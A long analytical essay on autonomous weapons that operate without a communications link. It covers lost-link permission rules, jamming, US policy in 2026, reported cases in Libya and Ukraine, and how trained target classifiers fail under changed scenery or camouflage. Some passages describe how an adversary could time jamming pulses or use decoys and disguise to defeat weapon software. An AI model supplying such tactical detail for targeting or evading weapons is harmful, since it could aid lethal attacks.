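Links often fail and recover several times in one flight, so designers must also decide what a weapon may do when contact returns. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article of August 2026 is mainly about this question. He argues that a weapon should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately", regaining a lost permission only after a deliberate check.

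If a weapon's signal hovered around a single threshold, the weapon would keep gaining and losing permission to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Leaving a gap between the thresholds for losing and regaining permission prevents this. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. Household thermostats have one too, because heating that came on at 19.9 degrees and went off at 20 would switch constantly.

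For a weapon, the larger concern is that an enemy can make the link repeatedly drop and return on purpose. Someone who controls the jammer can let a clean signal through at a moment that suits them.

The timeline below uses invented figures. A drone may attack launchers in its area only while its crew can watch and object. It loses that permission after one second without a message. One version of the software restores the permission when the first message gets through, and the other waits until messages have arrived without a gap for 30 seconds.

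| Time (seconds) | Event | Instant return | Return after 30 clean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Link working | May attack | May attack |
| 10 | Jamming starts | May attack | May attack |
| 11 | One second without a message | May only track | May only track |
| 40 | Jammer pauses | May attack | May only track |
| 41 | A decoy comes into view | Starts a 6-second dive | Tracks the decoy |
| 45 | Jamming resumes | Still diving | Still tracking |
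| 46 | One second without a message | Too low to pull out | Count returns to zero |
| 70 | Jamming ends | Already destroyed | Count starts again |
| 100 | 30 clean seconds | Already destroyed | May attack |

The crew of the first drone had a working link when it began its dive, but after half a minute without contact, they had only four seconds to notice the decoy, recognise it and object. The pause used up a munition at almost no loss to the enemy. The crew would have had the same four seconds to object if the software had mistaken a school bus for a launcher.

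Slow recovery also has disadvantages. The second drone could not attack for 89 seconds, though its link worked for the last 30. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would have covered about 330 metres in those 30 seconds. Ordinary fading lengthens the delay. If gaps occur at random once every m seconds on average, the average wait for a clean run of T seconds is m × (e^(T/m) − 1). With a gap every 20 seconds on average, the average wait is about 70 seconds for a 30-second run and more than six minutes for a 60-second run.

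Oktenli wants the requirement to specify a process rather than a universal figure, because he thinks a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. For each type of action, from navigating to attacking, designers would list what must be true before the weapon may do it. Lawyers and testers would see the list before the weapon entered service.

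He also wants a restored permission to depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a launcher, the link drops for 40 seconds, and the tracking software slips from the launcher to a lorry beside it. The old approval should not carry over to the lorry. This condition is sensible, because without it the machine would replace the operator's choice of vehicle with its own, though nobody had changed the instructions.

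Finally, he proposes that testers attack the recovery rule itself with pulses of interference while they plot the weapon's permissions. He says the Pentagon already requires tests against electronic attack but has not made this plot a standard part of them.

### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

One worry is that continuous jamming would turn an area into a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full authority on poor evidence doesn't defeat the jammer. This is correct, but it doesn't remove the sanctuary. Two other facts make the sanctuary smaller. Jamming the link does not protect a bridge or a bunker, because a weapon needs no link to strike a fixed target that people chose beforehand. A jammer that transmits all the time is also easier to find than one that pulses, so it may become a fixed target itself.

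Slow recovery also lets a jammer maintain a sanctuary with less jamming. With the figures in the timeline, a 1.1-second pulse every 30 seconds would keep the second drone from ever reaching 30 clean seconds, and the jammer would be on less than 4% of the time. The same pulses would block attacks by the drone with instant return for only a tenth of a second in each half minute.

Oktenli's proposal could address this, because it also lists fresh operator input and independent corroboration as ways to restore a permission. Between those pulses the crew have almost 29 seconds of clear link, which is usually enough to study a picture and approve one strike. A rule that accepts either 30 clean seconds or a new approval would force the enemy to jam for much longer. Once the signal was clean, the crew could choose a target again, but the weapon would not automatically regain the ability to choose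 one itself.

He makes a larger concession for continuous jamming. He suggests that a weapon might still attack some classes of target if several independent sensors on board agree, while others would need outside confirmation. For example, a drone might attack a radar that it both detects by its signal and recognises by its shape. This would shrink the sanctuary further, but only by letting the weapon select targets while nobody can reach it. Using two sensors makes a mistake about the type of object less likely, but a person still hasn't chosen that particular object, and the sensors don't show who is standing next to it.

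### The revision that was due in September 2026

The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the annual reviews give the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. No one can do either for a weapon that is out of contact, so a literal reading would rule out AI-guided weapons that operate without a link. But the requirement is that designers make systems controllable, and the words "as needed" are open to interpretation. Such a ban is also unlikely to be the intent, because the memorandum calls for removing obstacles to rapid adoption.

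The targeting doctrine of April 2026, in which AI acts under human monitoring, points towards less human involvement. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Monitoring a distant weapon requires a communications link, and Bloomberg's account mentions no rule for what the weapon should do when the monitoring stops.

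A Defense Department official played down the change, telling the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text does not require an operator in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select targets without further input.

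Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could help by writing the human role into law. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. This requirement would help with cases like the Shadow's, in which the public never learned the cause.

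No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, though one may exist, since the department approved the April doctrine without publishing it. Meanwhile, the department is setting up the command that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for establishing the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

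Written rules also depend on somebody checking that weapons follow them in service. In October the government's audit office published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including weapons and analysis tools. Three of the ten did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. But a faulty lost-link response can go unnoticed until a link fails in the field, and without monitoring, the people responsible for the weapon may not find out even then.

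## Weapons reported to attack without a link in Libya and Ukraine

In war, the enemy is usually the first to examine a weapon, so most public evidence about weapons attacking without a link comes from wreckage, from intelligence services with an interest in the outcome, and from manufacturers promoting their products. This evidence is more useful for establishing whether a weapon had a link than what it would have attacked. Anyone who opens up a drone can see whether it has a radio, but they also need to read its software and mission files to learn its intended targets.

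### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, described an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The internationally recognised government had begun the offensive a year earlier with Turkish help. The Panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives on its target and explodes.

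The Panel's report became famous for one sentence, which describes these weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and calls this a "fire, forget and find" capability. The part about data connectivity would also be true of a drone flying to stored coordinates, or of one diving on a lorry that its operator had marked. Only the word "find" suggests that the weapon chose its own target. The Panel doesn't report what the weapon searched for, over what area or for how long, so it's unclear what people had decided beforehand.

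The Panel also does not establish that a Kargu-2 ever attacked in this way. "Programmed to" describes a capability, and the "or" means that piloted drones may have carried out all the attacks. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2. The annex on the weapon is a single infographic, and the Panel's table of embargo violations records only that the Panel identified the weapon on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for the transfer. The same table lists a Harpy, the older weapon that searches for radars. If that identification is right, the Kargu-2 was not the only weapon in the war that could have looked for targets without a link.

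Some press coverage went further than the Panel. The Verge, in an article that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its legal casebook, reported that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" because of the drones. In the Panel's text, those words directly follow a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and appear to refer to those systems. The Verge also noted that the Panel never says outright that the drones killed anyone. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, made the same point in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). He added that an operator can fly the Kargu-2 manually, so finding one on a battlefield doesn't show which mode it was in.

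STM's statements conflict. According to The Independent, the company has said the Kargu uses machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets. After the Panel's findings became public, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. An arms company has reason to promote autonomy to buyers and to play it down when the UN is asking questions, so neither statement is strong evidence without an examination of the software.

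### Drones that finish an operator's attack

In Ukraine, drones that attack without a link usually use terminal guidance. As in the howitzer attack, an operator chooses and marks the target, and software completes the dive. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the software stores an image of the marked target and stays locked on to it, even if the target moves or jamming cuts the link. Russia introduced the technique with its Lancet-3 munition in 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

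The Molniya, a Russian drone of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300, carries a very basic form of target-tracking software. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to a target and the software then follows whatever stands out there by contrast and movement. It doesn't classify targets, so it can't tell a tank from a tractor. This version is therefore easy to fool and can't search for tanks on its own. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of them in September 2025.

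The software takes over for only a small part of that distance. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a jammer blocks the operator's commands 2 kilometres from the target, the drone has to fly 1.5 kilometres, for nearly a minute, with no link and nothing to lock on to. The head of another Ukrainian company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch.

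The same manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that it had trouble with moving targets, though it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. The Institute for the Study of War gives no hit rate, and combat videos are a poor substitute because each side prefers to publish its successes. One video from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software was only supposed to track the target the operator had chosen, and it failed to do so.

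Videos can also make a drone look more independent than it is. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says it has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would be impressive for onboard software. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like that of a drone flown by a person.

Some drones find the target as well as finishing the attack. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to the area where a target should be, after which the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. The operator has still chosen the target if the drone is looking for one particular vehicle, but not if it has only a description to match, as a Harpy does. The phrase "the AI takes over after jamming" accurately describes both cases, and the Molniya too.

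QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, likewise defines autonomy as beginning when a human is no longer required, either because jamming has cut the link and onboard programming has taken over or because the drone doesn't need a pilot. On this definition, a drone that flies home after losing contact has become autonomous. According to the essay, Ukrainian crews routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, but the drones that can find and strike targets without continuous control number in the thousands, compared with millions that are remotely controlled.

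### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at air bases there. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, put the number of drones at more than a hundred. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the pilots were in Ukraine, and one of the bases was 4,300 kilometres away in Irkutsk.

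The SBU said that some of the drones lost signal in flight and switched to artificial intelligence, following a preplanned route. According to the statement Janes quotes, the warhead then detonated automatically after the drone reached "a specifically designated target". Following the route would have required little artificial intelligence. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that the drones used ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which kept them on course when the pilots temporarily lost contact.

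People had decided much of the attack beforehand. According to UNN, the head of the SBU, Vasyl Maliuk, told reporters that each pilot had a specific aircraft to attack and a terrain model showing the relief, the houses and the route. Chatham House cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit weak spots. The Ukrainian site dev.ua describes software that recognised the type of aircraft and its vulnerable areas, with the operator making the final decision to strike "in most cases".

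It's less clear what target information a drone had stored when it lost its signal. "Specifically designated" could mean one particular bomber at a known parking place or any bomber of a given type. If the assigned aircraft had been moved, the drone might have hit bare concrete, aborted the attack, or hit a neighboring bomber. The SBU's statement is compatible with all three. But even if the software chose the target, it probably chose among military aircraft on a base that planners had studied, much as a sensor fuzed bomb's skeets pick targets within a column of tanks.

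The SBU hasn't said how many drones lost contact or how many of those hit anything, and "in most cases" allows for some strikes without an operator's decision. Yamada and Schaefer, who work for companies that sell autonomy to the Pentagon, called the attack semi-autonomous because operators tasked and launched the drones. That label is reasonable if Maliuk's account also holds for the drones that lost their signal.

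### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of it on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service as saying that the drone's key feature is "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets". *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) reports that Russia first used it in combat in February 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who examines captured drones, estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

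Recovered V2Us contain a good camera, a downward-facing laser rangefinder, a small Nvidia computer called a Jetson Orin, and a 128-gigabyte drive. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the drone navigates by comparing what its camera sees with pictures of the ground stored on the drive. Tomahawk missiles corrected their course in a similar way in 1991. A drone that can do this doesn't need satellite navigation, so jamming the satellite signal won't stop it.

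Early V2Us also carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a person could watch the video and fly the drone. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but that those from October and November had no external communication system. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that Beskrestnov knew of at least three without a modem. He pointed out that such a drone has no control link for electronic warfare to cut. The evidence for attack without a link is much stronger in Ukraine than in Libya.

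Evidence about who picks the target is weaker. CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open-source program that finds objects in pictures. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers with such equipment is very achievable, but warns that there is probably "a lot of nuance" in the Ukrainian claim. How well the software recognises anything depends on its training. These components show at most that a V2U could pick out a vehicle without help, since a drone flying to a building that planners chose might carry the same parts.

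In January 2026, prosecutors in Kharkiv region said they knew of 16 V2U strikes there. According to their account in Ракурс's *Армія РФ почала застосовувати по Харківщині ударні дрони з штучним інтелектом*, the drone compares the camera image with targets loaded in advance and decides on the attack itself. Like "pre-programmed targets", the phrase "targets loaded in advance" is ambiguous, because the loaded pictures could show one particular depot or depots in general.

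Beskrestnov's own explanation favours the second meaning. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he says that someone can show an AI-driven drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly a certain way and attack the first one it sees. The drone then determines which warehouse it hits. He was describing what such drones can do, not the orders for a known strike. He also says that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, and those could have been chosen in either way.

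Beskrestnov said that in May 2025, seven V2Us at the village of Velykyi Burluk detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle in the air and then attacked. CSIS adds that the drones had deviated from a preplanned mission, and treats the incident as evidence of decisions by the group. The evidence doesn't establish either claim. Somebody watching from the ground can't know that drones have deviated from their orders without knowing the orders. V2Us intercepted in the next two months also still had modems, so an operator may well have been watching the video and directing the attack.

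The Long War Journal is more cautious about the same report. It says that if the victims were civilians and the drones did select them, the software may be bad at distinguishing civilian from military targets, or Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them. The drones' wings had different colours, perhaps so that they could recognise one another with their cameras, though CSIS acknowledges that this explanation is an inference.

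### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS was more sceptical overall in its 2026 paper on defining autonomy. It described the link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without it. First-person-view drones typically need three to six people each to hit a target. Despite "the marketing noise", CSIS wrote, nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and Russia has come closest with the V2U.

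A few pages later, the same paper says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", and CSIS's study of the Russian drone industry says Russia has "likely" done so. These statements conflict with the sceptical one, but that one sets a very high standard for full autonomy: given a goal, a drone must work out everything else, including its route, its target and how to strike. A Harpy falls far short of that standard, yet it chooses which radar to hit. So even if nobody has fielded full autonomy in this sense, some drones may be choosing their own targets.

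Later evidence comes from a different drone, a Russian Molniya that exploded by a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts found that these Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted. Each carried a Jetson Orin computer. The computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

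The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, for instance a propane tank. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. That seems right about supervision, but it needs qualifying about the choice of target, because people had chosen the station. Picking a tank within it is closer to choosing an aim point on a building than to choosing the building. A drone free to fly on and look for tanks elsewhere would have much more discretion, but nothing reported so far indicates that this one was.

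In any case, the drone didn't reach a tank. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. So the three people died because a drone that nobody could correct hit an obstacle beside the civilian site people had sent it to attack, not because its software selected them. The evidence is incomplete, because reporters photographed the computers inside two other Molniyas but the article doesn't show the wreckage of this one.

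The clearest account of weapons choosing whom to kill comes from the Ukrainian side. *Line Crossed?*, published in Small Wars Journal in June 2026, relayed a New Scientist report about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. If this is accurate, people set the direction of flight but barely specified the targets, and the drones chose whom to attack. However, the account rests on one manufacturer's word about a single test.

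Ukraine has continued such experiments. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them by late August. A November 2026 study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, says Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian cruise missiles and drones that can search for and choose their targets. These reports, too, describe what weapons can do, and without details of a particular strike they don't show what a weapon did.

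### Who chose each target

The table sorts the cases by who chose the particular target, using "unknown" where the evidence can't place them.

| Case | Link during the attack | Who chose the particular target? |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drones with terminal guidance, Ukraine | Sometimes lost in the last stretch | The operator |
| Spiderweb drones that lost signal, 2025 | None | Probably a person, though the software may have picked among parked bombers |
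| V2Us at Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Possibly working | Unknown |
| V2Us without modems, from late 2025 | None | Unknown for any given strike; the weapon, if its orders were to hit the first warehouse it saw |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | None | People chose the petrol station; the software was to pick a tank there |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Not reported | The weapons, by their maker's account |

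A readable mission file would probably show whether the V2U had been given a place or a description of a target. Ukrainian experts could read the Molniya's files only because Russia had left them unencrypted. Russia could easily encrypt such files. Investigators could then confirm that an intact drone had no radio, but they could not tell what it had been looking for.

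## Whether limits hold when software is trained or given a general aim

Reading a weapon's files may not show what it would attack, even if they aren't encrypted. The computer in the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia held an easily read list of the kinds of object it was meant to attack. But the list doesn't specify what the software would accept as, say, a propane tank. That depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read the way they would read a list.

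The argument that a weapon out of contact stays within its instructions assumes that, before launch, people fixed everything it may do. This is true of most trained software. Engineers freeze its parameters before the weapon flies, so the same picture always gets the same answer. In an interview in Jordan Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a munition with a "deterministic algorithm" trained on pictures of Russian tanks. It flies to an area, turns on its seeker and rejects one image after another until it finds a tank.

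But people can fix a set without knowing what is in it. Nobody could list all the pictures that this algorithm would accept, because even at only 128 by 128 pixels, the number of possible grey pictures has more than 39,000 digits.

### Hard limits, written profiles and learned profiles

A hard limit is based on something the weapon can measure or count, such as its position, the time or the number of shots it has fired, so the weapon can obey it without recognising anything. A written profile describes the target in rules a person can read, while a learned profile is whatever a program accepts as a target after training on examples.

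| Limit | Example | What it depends on in flight | How people can check it before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | No attacks outside this box or after 14:00 | Navigation and a clock | Read the coordinates and test the cut-off |
| Written profile | Attack sources of signals between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz | A receiver that measures signals correctly | Read the rule and compare it with known signals |
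| Learned profile | Attack anything the software scores above 0.9 as a launcher | Surroundings similar to those in the training pictures | Try the software on sample pictures |

A written profile can be badly wrong. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. But the board of inquiry could point to those criteria and recommend tighter ones.

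Investigators would find that much harder with a learned profile. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that engineers can work methodically through the ways a rule-based system might fail because its rules are explicit. They can't try every input to a trained model, so they judge it by how it performs on a finite set of tests. An army that buys someone else's model may not know which pictures it was trained on.

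### How training draws a boundary

Engineers train a classifier to recognise launchers by giving it thousands of labelled pictures, not by describing what a launcher looks like. A training program adjusts the classifier's numbers until its scores fit the labels. The finished classifier gives any picture a score, and its designers choose the score above which it accepts a picture as a launcher. This divides all possible pictures into accepted and rejected ones, but nobody has written down where the boundary between them lies.

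A tiny classifier with invented numbers shows how the boundary can end up in the wrong place. It receives two facts about each picture. The shape, *s*, is 1 if the vehicle has a long tube on top and 0 if it doesn't. The ground, *g*, is 1 for sand and 0 for tarmac. In the training pictures, every launcher stood on sand and every lorry stood on tarmac. Training might then produce this formula, with anything above zero accepted as a launcher:

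score = 2*s* + 3*g* − 2.5

| Vehicle | *s* | *g* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on sand, as in training | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | Accepted |
| Lorry on tarmac, as in training | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | Rejected |
| Launcher on tarmac | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Rejected |
| Lorry on sand | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Accepted |

The classifier scores perfectly on its training pictures and on any test of similar pictures. It then misses a real launcher and mistakes a lorry for one, when the only change is where they are parked. Someone who reads the formula can spot the mistake, because it gives the ground more weight than the shape. A real network has millions of such weights, and usually no single one stands for "ground".

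Decoys exploit the same weakness. A decoy only has to match the features the software uses, which may be fewer than a person would check.

### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Real networks do take this shortcut. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested for it with radar pictures from MSTAR, a collection that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Modern networks score about 99% at naming the ten military vehicles in it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of background. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

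To test the effect of a change of scene, Shaya used a newer collection of pictures covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the network on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on pictures from a factory, a town and woodland.

| What the network saw | Correct in familiar scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
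| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would score 2.5%. The network did better in new scenes when the background was hidden, so the background had been misleading it. But even when shown only the vehicle, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem. It scored 16.8% on whole pictures in new scenes, and it relied on the background even more in familiar ones.

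Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle. A network trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60 identified 22.4% of vehicles correctly. Shaya then added 60-degree training pictures for 30 of the 40 types, to imitate a reference library with gaps. This lowered accuracy on the ten types still without such pictures to 9.0%, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their pictures as one of the other 30 types. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the published results don't include the network's confidence.

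These results weaken a safeguard discussed earlier, that a weapon should be permitted to do less when its evidence gets worse. The weapon would first have to detect that its evidence was worse, and a network that keeps answering with the names of vehicles it knows gives little sign of that. A weapon's error rates could differ from these percentages, because naming one vehicle type out of 40 is harder than telling a launcher from a car, and confusing two lorries may not change whether a weapon attacks. Most of the results also come from one network trained in one way.

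Shaya proposes constraining the learned profile with a written rule. The radar's angle is always known, so software can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest reference picture and pass doubtful cases to an analyst. A weapon without a communications link couldn't do this, so it would have to hold fire in those cases.

### Camouflage and disguise

An enemy can also change the appearance of the vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types and tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage material. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on a 100-point scale that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and clearly visible, so the main difficulty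 was telling similar types apart. The test included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which opposing sides use in the war in Ukraine.

Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and the detector remained as good on plain vehicles. So engineers can move a learned boundary back towards where they want it if they foresee the change, but an enemy can choose new camouflage after training ends.

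An image model's accuracy can vary widely even within one war. Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose model on 289 pictures of vehicles taken from three videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. Nobody had trained the model specifically for these vehicles, and a specialised one might do better. But an army that had tested it only on the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

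The opposite danger is that a hostile object passes for a harmless one. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied cameras that guard ports and ships against uncrewed attack boats. Specially designed hull patterns stopped the software from detecting a boat in up to 29% of attempts, but never made it classify the boat as harmless. Physical disguise was more effective and could defeat both the camera and a radar check.

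Reifschneider found that a simple check on how fast a boat was closing on the protected site flagged 94 to 95% of attackers posing as pleasure craft, if they came straight in at 15 to 20 knots. Combined with a check on speed alone, it also flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational traffic. A harbour can accept that false-alarm rate if each alarm alerts an operator, but not if each alarm fires a gun.

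### What hard limits still guarantee

Defenders of the boundedness argument can answer that hard limits don't depend on recognition. Engineers can measure a classifier's error rate only under test conditions, but a commander can partly control how many harmless vehicles the drone will meet by choosing the size and position of the box in which it may attack.

If unfamiliar scenery raised the error rate from 2% to 20%, the software would wrongly accept ten times as many vehicles. The drone still couldn't drop more bombs than it carries, or attack outside the box or after the deadline. Over an empty stretch of sea there may be nothing harmless to hit, so the quality of the software would hardly matter to bystanders.

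In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, bases a system of control on this. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk rating, a time window and a limit on what machines may do there. A drone would carry this map and change its behaviour whenever it crossed into a new cell or a window expired, so it would need no messages. Carey accepts that navigation drifts when an enemy jams satellite signals, but engineers can measure the drift and could refuse to certify a drone for any cell that requires more precision than it has.

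Carey is right that a map and a clock work without a link. But a cell's rating records what somebody believed about the place when they drew the map. If a family returns to a farmhouse in a "low-risk" cell, the drone can stay within every boundary and still be fully authorised to attack there. Carey acknowledges that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves is "the real work". The scheme also depends on certifying how well each weapon recognises its targets, and Shaya's network would have been certified as excellent if it had been tested on sandstone.

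### Commander's intent for machines

Every order discussed so far tells the weapon what to attack, even if only by description. Armies also give people a looser instruction called commander's intent, which states what an operation should achieve, so that subordinates can adapt if the plan fails or they lose contact. A platoon might have orders to seize a bridge so that a convoy can cross at dawn. If the platoon finds the bridge destroyed, it can look for a ford, because it knows the aim is to get the convoy across.

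In *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016), Massie, a Royal Air Force officer on exchange with the US Air Force, wanted to command machines in a similar way. He wrote that the bounds people place on a machine's authorised actions determine how much autonomy it has. A subordinate who approaches one of those bounds is supposed to report back for guidance, which a machine without a link can't do. Massie also expected people to trust machines least, and supervise them most, in unfamiliar surroundings near a reacting enemy. Jamming is usually heaviest there too, so people would often be unable to reach the machines that most needed supervision.

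In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute proposed a way to encode commander's intent for jammed drones. Doctrine divides that intent into the end state the commander wants and the key tasks needed to reach it. Corbett would load the key tasks before launch, along with a ranked list of enemy systems to look for and the areas where they might be. Software could help extract the tasks from written orders, though he notes that little of the research on this has a military focus.

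In his example, a jammed drone falls back on these tasks. It visits the areas in order, looks for anything on the list, and calculates the coordinates of what it finds. It then flies back towards the place where it lost contact until it can send its report. People then decide whether to fire artillery.

The drawback is that reports arrive late. A drone that finds a launcher 10 kilometres inside the jammed area and flies home at 60 kilometres an hour will report it ten minutes later, and the launcher may have gone by then. Commanders will be tempted to let the drone strike on its own. Corbett allows for a version in which destroying the target is the key task. That drone would have discretion over targets, because it would attack whatever its software matched to the list.

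Corbett's proposal covers only part of what officers mean by commander's intent. A platoon leader uses the end state to work out tasks that nobody listed, such as finding the ford, whereas Corbett's drone carries out the tasks on its list. Corbett sees limiting the drone to "specific, close-ended tasks" as a way to ease ethical concerns, and this limit does make its behaviour much easier to check before launch.

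### Two orders for the same aircraft

The commander of an armed drone that will have no communications link could order it to "strike emitters of this type in this box until 14:00" or to "keep the corridor clear of air defences". The drone might destroy the same radar under either order, but the second leaves much more for it to decide.

| Question | The emitter order | The corridor order |
|---|---|---|
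| What kind of thing is a target? | People described the signal | The machine settles what belongs to an air defence |
| Where may it attack? | In the box | Anywhere it finds a threat to the corridor |
| When must it stop? | At 14:00 | No stated time |
| Which particular object does it attack? | The machine settles this | The machine settles this |
| What may it do? | Strike | Strike, jam, lure or block, if it is able to |
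| When has it done enough? | When the time or ammunition runs out | When it calculates that the corridor is "clear" |

The difference in area alone is large. Suppose the corridor is 100 kilometres long and 10 wide, and the enemy's missiles have a range of 40 kilometres. A launcher could threaten the corridor from anywhere in an area of nearly 15,000 square kilometres, while a box 10 kilometres on each side covers 100 square kilometres.

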